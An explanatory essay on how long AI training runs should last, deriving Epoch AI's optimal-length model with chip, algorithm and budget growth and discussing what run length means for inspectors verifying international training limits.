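# The longest worthwhile AI training run, for open and covert programmes

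## Why the length of a training run matters

A training run is one continuous effort to produce an AI model by computation. The model consists of weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input, and the run ends when the developer stops adjusting them. Its length is the calendar time from start to finish. The best length depends partly on economics, because chips and training methods improve every year and a developer who begins today forgoes any improvements that arrive before the run ends. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that lengthening a run stops being worthwhile at about nine months. Run length also matters for arms control. Several groups have proposed international agreements to limit AI training. A state that secretly broke such an agreement would face a different choice from a company, because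 it could not easily replace its chips and every extra month would give others more time to discover the programme.

During a training run, the developer feeds the model text or other data in batches. For each batch, the chips compute the model's predictions, measure the error, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce it. A large run repeats this thousands or millions of times. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described such runs as using hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Frontier projects now need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. No single chip can hold a large model, so each one stores a portion of the weights and the chips exchange results during training.

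Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how the institute fills gaps in its database of models, gives a rule of thumb that training a typical language model takes about six FLOP per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its training data. Two of these make the prediction and four work out the correction. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of data therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total grows in proportion to both the number of weights and the amount of data.

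Developers have paid that bill because more compute has generally produced better models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, controlling for release date and developer. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a rise of 0.79 in the log-odds of the score, enough to lift a model from 50% to about 69%. At the frontier, the paper attributes 80–90% of performance to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold among the top-scoring models in its data. Across all 809 models, however, compute explains only about a third of the variation in scores, and a single firm can train two models that differ more than fortyfold in how much performance they get from each FLOP. The data end in March 2025. Training compute is therefore a fairly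 good guide to which developers can reach the frontier, but only roughly indicates what a particular model can do.

### From chips to FLOP

Four quantities give the total for a run:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed, in FLOP per second, comes from the manufacturer's specification. Utilisation is the share of that peak that training achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, a 2020 image model whose training took the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for roughly 2,500 days. A V100 peaks at 125 trillion FLOP per second, so at 30% utilisation the run used 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Twenty-five chips running for 100 days would give the same total as 250 chips running for ten.

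Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent, named after a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. One H100-equivalent is about 990 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, in which each number has sixteen binary digits. (Nvidia's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion with "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the multiplications, and half that without it.) *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) equates about one and a half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips with one H100-equivalent. Huawei's Ascend 910C, at 780 to 800 trillion FLOP per second, is worth about 0.8.

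Combining figures from different sources can cause errors because they may define an H100-equivalent differently. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines it by 8-bit speed, which for an H100 is 1,979 trillion operations per second without the sparsity shortcut. For most chips, the number of H100-equivalents is about the same whether the definition uses 8-bit or 16-bit speed, since halving the precision roughly doubles their speed. But the FLOP total can differ, because a developer who can train in 8-bit arithmetic gets up to twice as many operations from the same chips in the same time.

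Together, 100,000 H100-equivalents have a peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, training achieves about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so a one-year run (about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds) comes to about 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The table compares this with a shorter and a longer run on the same chips. It also uses two existing models for comparison: GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP according to *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), and xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

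| Length of run | Total FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 15 | 0.6 |
| One year | 1.25 × 10²⁷ | 60 | 2.5 |
| Three years | 3.75 × 10²⁷ | 180 | 7.5 |

There may be training runs larger than the largest known one, since developers do not publish the compute behind many of their newest models. The forum post *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* guesses at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026, which would match the one-year run in the table.

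The total changes by a factor of twelve between the first row and the last, with the same hardware. Uncertainty about utilisation matters much less. The one-year run gives 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 30% utilisation and 1.56 × 10²⁷ at 50%. The figure of 100,000 chips is also realistic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers each used between about 0.6 million and 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, although much of that capacity went to serving customers and running experiments.

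Forecasts of future training compute also depend on how long the run is assumed to last, though this assumption is sometimes easy to miss. Berg and Ho calculated that a US national project could carry out a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, assuming the run lasted 100 days. Running the same chips for a year would yield more than three and a half times as much compute. Developers have used both more chips and longer runs, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

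### Start now or wait

Without a deadline, the longest run would always be best. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) analyses the case where a developer needs a trained model by a fixed date and must decide when to start training. A developer who starts early has many months of computation but must use today's chips and methods. Starting later leaves fewer months, but the chips do more work per dollar and the methods need less work for the same result. In the simplest version of the problem, the developer buys the hardware and chooses the method on the first day of the run, and cannot change either until it ends.

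Weighing one side against the other requires a way to express steady improvement. Because growth happens throughout the year, it is convenient to use a continuous rate g, defined so that after t years a quantity is e^(gt) times its starting value. If the quantity triples every year, e^g = 3, so g = ln 3 = 1.10. A continuous rate of 1.10 therefore means growth of 200% in a year, not 110%. Where a source gives a doubling time instead, the rate is ln 2 divided by that time in years. Epoch AI reports that the computation a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled about every 2.5 years, which is a rate of about 0.28.

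When two improvements multiply, their continuous rates add. Epoch AI's central estimates are that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year and that hardware price-performance rises 1.35-fold. Together, these give a factor of 4.05 a year, or a continuous rate of 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40.

Multiplying the two only makes sense if better methods and more arithmetic are in some way interchangeable, as the concept of effective compute assumes. Effective compute is the number of FLOP in a run multiplied by how efficiently the training method uses them, relative to a base year. If the methods of 2027 reach a given level of capability with a third of the FLOP that the methods of 2026 needed, then 10²⁶ FLOP spent in 2027 count as 3 × 10²⁶ in 2026 terms. Mertens and colleagues use the same concept and find that advances shared across the field raised effective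 compute 7.5-fold between their earliest group of models, released up to the third quarter of 2023, and their latest, released from mid-2024 to early 2025.

A single multiplier for "better methods" is a simplification, perhaps a serious one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence, partly by extrapolation, that most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from replacing an older type of network with the transformer and from better balancing the size of a model against the amount of data. Both changes bring larger benefits as the scale of training grows. If that is right, the measured rate of progress depends on the size of the model and the older method it is compared with, and a programme with few chips might gain less from each year's new methods than the rate measured at the frontier.

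With these caveats, an example shows why waiting can yield more compute. A developer has a fixed sum to spend and a deadline three years away, and chips and methods together improve by a factor of 4.05 a year. Let one unit be the effective compute that the money would yield in a year of training on today's chips with today's methods. Starting at once yields three units. Waiting two years and training for one yields about 16, because chips and methods are then 4.05² times better. Waiting until the last month gives the best chips and methods but only a twelfth of a year to use them, which yields about 5. The best starting date is between the extremes, and the full three-year run yields the least of these options.

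### What an inspector needs to know

An agreement to limit AI training needs a defined limit and a way to check compliance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Checking compliance depends largely on tracking chips, which is easier than tracking ideas: computing resources are measurable, and few companies have them in quantity (United Nations, *Verification of Frontier AI*, 2025). In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the job into three tasks: making sure that monitored facilities follow the rules, making sure that new chips go only to those facilities, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. Inspections, suppliers' records and aerial images could all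 help find undeclared chips, though according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), such methods would probably struggle to detect sites that are underwater or otherwise well hidden.

The length of a training run matters little for monitored chips. Shavit proposed that inspectors pick chips at random and read a log of what each has been doing. A cheat who spreads a run over more months can use fewer chips, but each chip then faces more rounds of inspection. These effects nearly cancel, and Shavit estimates that the longer run improves the cheat's chance of evasion by less than 5%. Length matters more for hidden chips, which inspectors cannot sample. An intelligence agency can at best estimate how many there are, and hence their speed in FLOP per second, but the agreement limits total FLOP. To calculate that total, the agency has to assume how many seconds the run lasts.

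The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, for example, would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year, so they would need five years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP at which training would become illegal. They would need two years in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, the settings that Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate the cost of runs. The slower of these two set-ups would cross the agreement's lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in eighteen days.

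The same calculation in reverse shows how many hidden chips inspectors would have to find. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, a state would need about 320 H100s to finish a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, 80 in a year, or 27 in three years.

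## The basic model: waiting against starting now

Astronomers studied when to start long computations well before AI training became expensive. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a December 1999 paper by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, considers a researcher with a fixed budget and one large computation to run. It assumes that the computing speed a given sum can buy doubles every 18 months, a common form of Moore's law. The researcher can buy a computer and start today, or wait and buy a faster one for the same money. The paper is partly a joke, but its mathematics is sound, and Epoch AI's model of AI training rests on the same idea.

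Let N be the number of months the job would take on a computer bought today. After s months of waiting, the same money buys a computer 2^(s/18) times faster, so the job is done after

finishing time = s + N × 2^(−s/18)

Waiting an extra month adds a month to the first term. It also shortens the calculation, because computers get about 1/26 faster each month. That saves more than a month only if the calculation would take longer than 26 months (exactly 18/ln 2). Any job that today's computer could finish sooner than that should therefore start at once. A longer job, whatever its size, should wait until a new computer could do it in 26 months.

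The gain from waiting is small for jobs just above the threshold. For a job that would take 41.2 months today, Gottbrath and colleagues find that the best plan is to wait a year and then compute for 26 months, which saves only 3.25 months. The gain is far larger for a job that would take ten years today. By the same formula, the best plan is to wait 40 months, and the job would finish after 66 months instead of 120.

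Frenkel (2012), in *Simulations*, a guide to the pitfalls of simulating molecules, presented the same problem as a race between a group that starts immediately on the fastest computer available and a group that waits for a faster one. The first group wins if its calculation takes less than 2.17 years, which is the same 26 months. Frenkel concluded that nobody should buy a computer for a calculation that will take several years, but cautioned that Moore's law is an extrapolation and will fail at some point. *Computational Asteroseismology* reports that processor speeds quadrupled soon after a custom parallel computer for studying stars was finished, so 16 new processors could have matched it.

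Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, applied the idea to AI in an interview, *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (Filan, 2024). Filan called the effect "a reverse interest rate", because money buys more computation later than it does now, and Sevilla agreed. Sevilla compared it to the sequencing of human DNA in the 1990s, when, as he recalled, a project with newer technology overtook one that had started years earlier. The two projects actually finished their first drafts at about the same time, partly because the older one sped up in response, but the analogy still works because the newer one had started eight years later.

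### Deriving the best length

Sevilla and colleagues fix the finishing date, T, and look for the start date, S, that gives the most computation by then, whereas the astronomers fixed the size of the job and looked for the earliest finish. In their model, the developer has a fixed sum of money, spends all of it on chips on the first day of the run, and uses those chips until the deadline.

Let H(S) be the price-performance of chips on sale at date S, in FLOP per second per dollar. If it grows at a continuous yearly rate g_H from today's level H₀, then

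H(S) = H₀ e^(g_H S)

The chips run for T − S years. Apart from the number of seconds in a year, which does not affect the choice, each dollar yields

F(S) = H(S) × (T − S)

A later start raises the first factor and lowers the second. To find the best balance, differentiate F with respect to S. The derivative of H(S) is g_H H(S), and the derivative of T − S is −1, so the product rule gives

dF/dS = g_H H(S)(T − S) − H(S) = H(S) [g_H (T − S) − 1]

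H(S) is always positive, so the sign depends on the bracket. While more than 1/g_H years remain before the deadline, the bracket is positive and waiting increases the total. Once less than that remains, waiting reduces it. The maximum is where the bracket equals zero, which gives the best run length:

L = T − S = 1/g_H

The answer does not depend on the size of the budget or on today's price-performance. The deadline matters only if it is less than 1/g_H away, in which case the developer should start immediately.

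The best length is always about 1.44 (1/ln 2) times the doubling time. With a doubling time of 18 months, this gives 26 months, the same as the astronomers' figure. The two problems have the same solution because in both, a short delay reduces the computing time by a fraction 1/L and improves the chips by a fraction g_H for each unit of time. When a best-timed run ends, the newest chips on sale therefore offer e (about 2.7) times as much computation per dollar as the ones the developer has been using.

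Sevilla and colleagues illustrate the model with a budget of $1 billion and a deadline of 2030. They assume that a dollar bought 6.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second in 2022 and that g_H is 0.281. If the chips ran at full speed throughout, starting in 2022 would give about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the deadline. Starting in mid-2026 would give the most, 2.5 × 10²⁸. Waiting until 2029 would give 1.4 × 10²⁸, slightly less than starting in 2022.

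### Adding better algorithms and growing budgets

Chips are not the only thing that improves. If training methods become more efficient at rate g_S and the developer fixes the method at the start, then a later start also means a better method. The money available may grow too, at rate g_I, as investors become more willing to pay for AI. Effective compute is then the product of three growing quantities and the time remaining. Multiplying exponentials adds their rates, so the derivation goes through as before with the sum in place of g_H:

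L = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I)

Each additional source of improvement shortens the best run because it gives the developer another reason to wait. The budget term holds only if the developer spends everything on the first day. If new money can buy extra chips during the run, growing budgets shorten the best run less, or not at all.

For the chip rate, Sevilla and colleagues used a trend that Epoch AI had fitted to 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72), which gives the rate of 0.281. The doubling time was 2.07 years among processors commonly used for machine learning and 2.95 years among those with the best price-performance in each month. Counting only improvements in chips, these doubling times imply best run lengths of 3.0 and 4.3 years.

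The algorithm rate of 0.541 per year comes from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They retrained a series of image classifiers and counted the FLOP each needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model that put the correct label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of test images. By 2019, the most efficient classifier needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Dividing ln 44 by seven years gives the rate.

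That measurement depends somewhat on how long AlexNet trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and Hernandez and Brown note that stopping there would have reduced the improvement from 44-fold to 30-fold. The rate would then be 0.49, and the best run length for chips and algorithms together would rise only from 14.6 to 15.6 months. A bigger problem is that the rate was measured on image classifiers. Hernandez and Brown found faster progress in machine translation and in two games, Go and Dota. Sevilla and colleagues call the algorithm rate the biggest uncertainty in their model and suspect the true figure is higher, which would make the best run shorter.

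To estimate how fast budgets grow, Sevilla and colleagues started with the computation used in large training runs, which they estimated doubles every 6.3 months, a growth rate of about 1.31. They subtracted 0.281 for better chips and attributed the remaining 1.03 to rising investment.

This growth rate is probably too high for the largest models. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found a doubling time of 5.7 months for ordinary models since 2010 but 9.9 months for the largest models since late 2015. The slower trend rests on only 16 models, and they acknowledge that the slowdown could be noise. If it is real, the best run length, allowing for both better chips and growing budgets, is 14 months instead of nine.

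Longer runs also account for part of the growth in computation, about a third since 2018 according to Epoch AI. Sevilla and colleagues mention longer runs in a note but judge their effect small, based on a few examples. Counting that third as investment makes the calculation slightly circular, because past increases in run length then count as a reason for shorter runs. Removing a third of the 1.31 would also give a best length of about 14 months.

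With the original inputs, the results are:

| What improves while the developer waits | Combined yearly rate | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.281 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.822 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

The last row originally gave 2.5 months because the calculation used 3.84 for the growth of budgets instead of 1.03. Epoch AI corrected the table in June 2023, but copies on discussion forums and the concluding text of Epoch AI's own page still have the old figure. The headline claim that runs will last less than 14 to 15 months comes from the second row, and Epoch AI's more recent estimate of about nine months updates that row with faster rates of progress.

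An anecdote from Sevilla's interview with Filan provides a rough check on that row. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, cost about $100,000 to train, and five years later he trained an equivalent for about $700. A 143-fold fall in five years is a continuous rate of 0.99 per year, which implies a best run length of about one year. This is a single small model with an approximate starting cost, but it suggests that 1.2 years was a reasonable estimate for language models too.

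### How much a badly timed run loses

Epoch AI calls its result the "longest training run", which may suggest a hard limit. Sevilla and colleagues do not calculate how much a developer loses by missing the best length, but it follows from their formula. A run of length L that ends at the deadline yields an amount proportional to L e^(−gL), where g is the combined rate. If the run is x times as long as the best one, then L = x/g. Dividing its yield by the yield of the best run gives

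share of the maximum = x e^(1−x)

The growth rate cancels out, so the percentages below apply to every row of the earlier table. The last column uses the best run length for chips and algorithms as an example.

| Length relative to the best | Share of maximum effective compute | Length if the best is 14.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 53% | 3.7 months |
| Half | 82% | 7.3 months |
| Equal | 100% | 14.6 months |
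| One and a half times | 91% | 22 months |
| Twice | 74% | 29 months |
| Three times | 41% | 44 months |
| Five times | 9% | 73 months |

A run twice the best length gets 26% less effective compute than the maximum, and a run three times the best length gets 59% less. But any run between about 0.6 and 1.5 times the best length, or 9 to 22 months in this example, gets at least 90% of the maximum. Missing the best length by a few months is therefore a minor mistake, and it would be hard to avoid because the growth rates are so uncertain.

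The loss in capability is smaller still. Mertens and colleagues estimate how scores on MMLU-Pro rise with compute. By their estimate, if the best-timed run produced a model that scored 50%, a run twice as long would produce one that scored roughly 47%, and a run three times as long roughly 42%. In terms of delay, a developer who trained for 29 months would end up with a model that a best-timed rival with the same budget could have had four and a half months earlier. For a 44-month run, the gap would be 13 months.

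In the interview, Sevilla said that developers who start in the last year of a ten-year training run would completely outclass it. At the 2022 rates of improvement in chips and algorithms, the ten-year run would produce about 1/160 as much effective compute as a one-year run with the same budget and finishing date. A ten-year run makes sense only for a developer who has no access to the improvements.

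For the developer with three years until the deadline and improvement by a factor of 4.05 a year, the formula gives a best training length of eight and a half months, which yields about 17.5 units of effective compute. Training for a full year yields about 16.4 units, only 6% less.

### Developers without a deadline

Sevilla and colleagues argue that the model does not require anyone to plan around a deadline. Few developers set a completion date years in advance, and researchers are often happy to let a run continue if the results keep improving. But many laboratories start runs at different times. Among those that release a model in a given quarter, the one with the most effective compute will be the one whose run was closest to the best length, whether or not it chose that length deliberately. On this view, 1/g limits the length of the runs behind leading models, because laboratories that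 train for much longer lose their lead.

The reply works if laboratories have similar budgets. When they do not, run length matters less than money. A laboratory that trains for twice the best length can make up the loss by spending 36% more. By Epoch AI's estimates, the largest of five leading developers used nearly three times as much computing power as the smallest at the end of 2025. If each devoted the same share of its chips to training, the largest could train for three times the best length and still produce more effective compute than the smallest could at the best length. Competition would therefore rule out runs of five or ten years but put only weak pressure on laboratories choosing between nine and eighteen months.

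There is a better defence, in my view, in the astronomers' version of the problem, which has no deadline at all.

A run of length 1/g is best both for a developer who wants the most capability by a fixed date and for one who wants to reach a particular level of capability as early as possible. The result does not apply to a developer with no rivals and no reason to hurry, because a longer run on the same chips always produces more.

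### Progress that comes in jumps

The derivation treats progress as a smooth curve, but chips arrive in generations. Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of AI chips sold each quarter grew by an average of 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. Growth was only about 6% a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. For an individual buyer, the change was more abrupt. A dollar spent on the Blackwell-based GB200 at the end of 2024 bought about 1.9 times as much performance as a dollar spent on H100s a few months earlier.

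Sevilla and colleagues expect jumps to move the best length by "a few months" at times and to leave the main conclusions intact. A simple case can test this. Suppose that a new generation arrives exactly every two years and offers 1.75 times as much computation per dollar, which is the same average pace as a rate of 0.281. Algorithms improve smoothly at 0.541. Between releases, waiting brings only better algorithms, and the best length on that basis alone is 1/0.541 years, or 22 months. But it also pays to wait for a release that is due soon:

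- If the last release before the deadline comes between 6 and 22 months ahead of it, the developer should start on the day of that release.
- If it comes less than six months ahead, too little time remains to make good use of the new chips. The developer should start 22 months before the deadline on the old ones.
- If it comes more than 22 months ahead, the developer should buy the new chips but wait until 22 months remain.

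The best length can therefore be anywhere from 6 to 22 months, compared with 14.6 months under smooth progress. A shift of up to about eight months is somewhat more than "a few", but the order of magnitude is the same. The start date matters more than it would under smooth progress, because buying chips the day before a release provides 43% less computation than buying them the day after.

These shifts depend on knowing the release dates. If new generations came at random moments with the same expected rate of growth, the time since the last one would not help a developer predict the next, and the run with the highest expected output would again last 1/g. Sevilla and colleagues argue that uncertainty should shorten runs further, because it makes investors avoid locking up money in long projects. That is plausible for a cautious developer, but it depends on risk aversion, which the model does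 not include.

### Rented chips

A developer who buys chips pays the same price whether the run lasts a month or a year, so a longer run gets more from each chip. Someone who rents pays by the hour, so a thousand chips for a hundred days cost the same as ten thousand chips for ten days, and the factor T − S disappears from the formula. If rents fall and algorithms improve, the renter should wait until just before the deadline and train very briefly on as many chips as possible. Sevilla and colleagues accept that their model does not apply to a renter who needs only a small fraction of the available capacity, and they did not study this case in depth. They focused mainly on the largest models, whose developers, such as Google and Meta, usually owned their hardware.

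However, a company that owns many chips can be in nearly the same position as a renter, because it can use them to serve customers for most of the year and then switch them to training for a few months. Epoch AI maintains that hardware progress still matters to such companies, because whenever they buy chips they give up the chance to buy better ones later. This is a good reason to time purchases carefully, but it has less bearing on the length of any one run. Frontier developers cannot compress a year's training into a week mainly because nobody has fifty times as many chips to spare, or could easily make them work together on one model. For developers who can move chips between tasks, 1/g is best treated as an upper limit on run length, and the number of chips they can assemble determines how much shorter their runs can be.

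The argument for renting late also assumes that rents fall, and in the autumn of 2026 they were rising. The hourly rent of an H100 on the trading platform Ornn rose 22% in the month to 7 September, from $2.69 to $3.28 (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). The article attributes the rise to a shortage of newer chips, which pushed buyers back to the H100, which was introduced in 2022. Ten days later the cloud company Nebius announced increases of 17–21% for Nvidia chips from 1 October (钛媒体, *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*). At the 2022 rate of algorithmic progress, a 22% rise in rent cancels more than four months of improvement in training methods. Rents are volatile and one month does not establish a trend, but a renter who expected such increases to continue would do better to train early.

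## When chips and methods can be upgraded during the run

In the basic model, a developer chooses chips and a training method on the first day and keeps both until the end. In practice, developers regularly save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and of the state of the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight adjustments). They do this mainly to avoid losing the whole run in a crash, but a saved run can also resume on different chips or with a different method. When Epoch AI's model appeared on a discussion forum in 2022, several readers objected that a long run should not fall behind one started later if it can adopt the same improvements along the way.

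The objection is partly right, but how much it changes the answer depends on what the developer can upgrade.

### Adding chips

The option of swapping chips matters only if more money arrives during the run. Sevilla and colleagues point out that, with a fixed budget, one purchase date gives the most computation per dollar before the deadline, so the developer should spend all the money then.

Let I(t) be the total money available by date t, growing at rate g_I. The developer spends everything available on the start date S, then spends new money on the latest chips as it comes in. By the deadline T, the run has performed

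F(S) = H(S) I(S) (T − S) + ∫ H(u) I′(u) (T − u) du, with u running from S to T

The first term is the work of the original chips, and the integral adds the work of the later ones. At each date u, new money arrives at rate I′(u) and buys chips with price-performance H(u), which run for the remaining T − u years. Let L be the run length T − S, with rates of change given in multiples of H(S) I(S), the speed of the original chips. A small delay to the start changes the first term at the rate (g_H + g_I)L − 1, as in the basic model with a growing budget. It changes the integral at the rate −g_I L, because money that would have bought chips during the run is now spent on the opening purchase. The two g_I terms cancel, so the total rate of change is zero when g_H L = 1, and the best run length is again 1/g_H, or 3.6 years at the 2022 rate. With swapping, a growing budget is no longer a reason to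 wait, because money that arrives during the run can still buy chips for it.

At the 2022 rates, a developer with a growing budget loses little by starting late, so 3.6 years is only a loose target. About 94% of the computation in a run of that length would come from chips bought after it started. A one-year run would yield 82% of the maximum, compared with 58% when the budget is fixed.

So far the calculation leaves out better algorithms. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case developed by Sebastian DeLorenzo, in which the developer can add chips throughout but must keep the method chosen on the first day. The whole expression for F(S) is then multiplied by A(S), the efficiency of the best method at the start date, which grows at rate g_S. The best length L solves

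(1 + g_S/(g_I + g_H)) g_H L + (g_S g_I/(g_I + g_H)²)(e^((g_I + g_H)L) − 1) = 1

The equation balances what a short delay gains against what it loses. The 1 on the right is the loss of a little computing time on the original chips. On the left, g_H L is the gain from buying better chips at the start. The rest of the left side is the gain from a better method, which equals g_S multiplied by all the computation in the run, measured in years of work by the original chips. The equation contains an exponential because later purchases are larger and buy better chips, so the total computation grows exponentially with L.

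Two special cases confirm this reading. If methods never improve (g_S = 0), the equation reduces to g_H L = 1, the swapping result above. If budgets never grow (g_I = 0), it reduces to (g_H + g_S)L = 1, the basic result for chips and algorithms.

No algebraic solution exists, but a numerical one is easy to find. With g_H = 0.281, g_I = 1.03 and g_S = 0.541, the equation becomes

0.397 L + 0.324 (e^(1.311 L) − 1) = 1

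At L = 0.85 years, the two terms are 0.34 and 0.66, which add up to 1, so the best length is 10.2 months. About three quarters of the gain from a short delay at that point comes from better methods, and the rest from better chips.

When all three quantities grow, adding chips makes the best run longer than the 6.5 months found when swapping is impossible, but still shorter than the 14.6 months the model gives for constant budgets. Much of the computation comes from chips that arrive late, and all of them have to use the method chosen on the first day, so an old method holds the run back more when the budget grows fast. Epoch AI's page still concludes that swapping removes the effect of rising budgets, giving a range of 1.2 to 3.6 years. DeLorenzo's case shows that this is wrong when methods improve and the developer cannot change them.

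The same problem affects the more recent estimate of about nine months. Epoch AI left out budget growth because it believes developers can add newly acquired chips mid-run "with engineering effort", but the estimate also assumes a fixed method. With the same rates for chips and algorithms, and budgets growing at the 2022 rate, DeLorenzo's equation gives 6.6 months instead of 8.6. With slower budget growth of 0.6, it gives 7.3 months.

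### How easily developers can add chips

Moving a run to different chips is routine, at least for medium-sized models. Marin, an open project that publishes detailed training records, began training a model with 32 billion weights on four groups of Google's TPU v5p chips. It lost one group when spare capacity ran out, then moved the run to a large block of older v4 chips about a tenth of the way through. The only change to training that Marin describes is that it slightly reduced the batch size for a while so that each batch would divide evenly among three groups.

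Adding chips without pausing is harder. In ordinary training, every chip waits for the others at each step, so the whole system must stop and reorganise when the number of chips changes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a method that avoids this. It divides the chips into groups that each train their own copy of the model, and merges the copies piece by piece without waiting for slow or missing groups. When the team intermittently doubled the number of groups, training took 25% less time. The ordinary method saved no time, because reorganising and communicating over long distances cancelled the gain. Test scores stayed about the same.

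The team also ran two types of TPU together, with the slowest group trailing the fastest by 18% before the researchers added further variation. The model scored about as well as one trained with every group waiting for the slowest, and no group lost computing time to waiting. These tests used models with 2 billion weights, tiny by frontier standards, so they show that the technique works but not how large any penalty would be at the largest scale.

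*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* reports that people associated with EleutherAI, an open research group, claimed that OpenAI changed GPT-4's hardware midway through training and that this lengthened the run.

New chips may also suit a model with different dimensions. Chip generations differ in memory, connection speed and the number formats they handle quickly, and developers choose a model's dimensions partly to fit their chips. A run that moves to new chips but keeps the model's old dimensions may therefore benefit less from them than a new run would. The swapping integral does not include this loss.

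### Adopting better methods

Methods matter more than chips here because they improve faster. If a developer could adopt every new method during a run, most of the reason to wait would seem to disappear.

Epoch AI's model does not include this possibility, but extending it is straightforward. Suppose that a run in progress can adopt a fraction f of the gains from better algorithms as they appear, and that only runs that start later can use the rest. Chips are bought once, at the start, with a fixed budget. Define two rates:

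b = f g_S, the improvement that a run can adopt while under way

a = g_H + (1 − f) g_S, the improvement available only to later starters

A run of length L that ends at the deadline then yields effective compute proportional to

e^(−(a + b)L) × (e^(bL) − 1)/b

The first factor is the penalty for starting with older chips and methods. The second adds up the work of the run, which becomes more efficient at rate b as it goes on. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best length:

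L = ln(1 + b/a)/b

As f approaches zero, this becomes 1/(g_H + g_S), the basic result. The table uses Epoch AI's central estimates, g_H = 0.30 and g_S = 1.10. The third column is for a developer who can also add chips from a budget growing at the 2022 rate, and combines the formula with the swapping integral. The last two columns assume a fixed budget and give the yield of longer runs as a share of the maximum for the same f.

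| Fraction of gains adopted mid-run (f) | Best length, fixed budget | Best length, growing budget | Yield of a two-year run | Yield of a three-year run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6 months | 6.6 months | 46% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 10.9 months | 8.5 months | 67% | 35% |
| 1 | 16.8 months | 16.8 months | 95% | 76% |

Even if a run could adopt every new chip and method, the best length would only double, to about 17 months, rather than rise to the 40 months that chip progress alone would imply. Early work contributes less than later work because it uses older methods, so a developer who waits for better chips gives up only the least productive months. Growing budgets make no difference in this row because chips bought late can use the latest methods.

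The effect on very long runs is much larger. A three-year run with fixed methods wastes more than four fifths of what the developer could have had, while one with fully upgradable methods wastes about a quarter. The checkpoint objection is therefore a weak argument that a 17-month run is better than a nine-month one, but a strong argument that a run of two or three years need not be a serious mistake.

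The formula assumes that switching to a new method during a run takes no extra resources and works as well as starting with it. A reply in the 2022 forum discussion questioned this, using the example of OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. OpenAI repeatedly changed the system's design while training it, then trained a new version from scratch with the final design. The new version needed only 20% of the training and won 98% of its games against the original. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first run, since OpenAI used it to work out the final design. Still, the later run got much of the benefit of those improvements.

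### What developers can change

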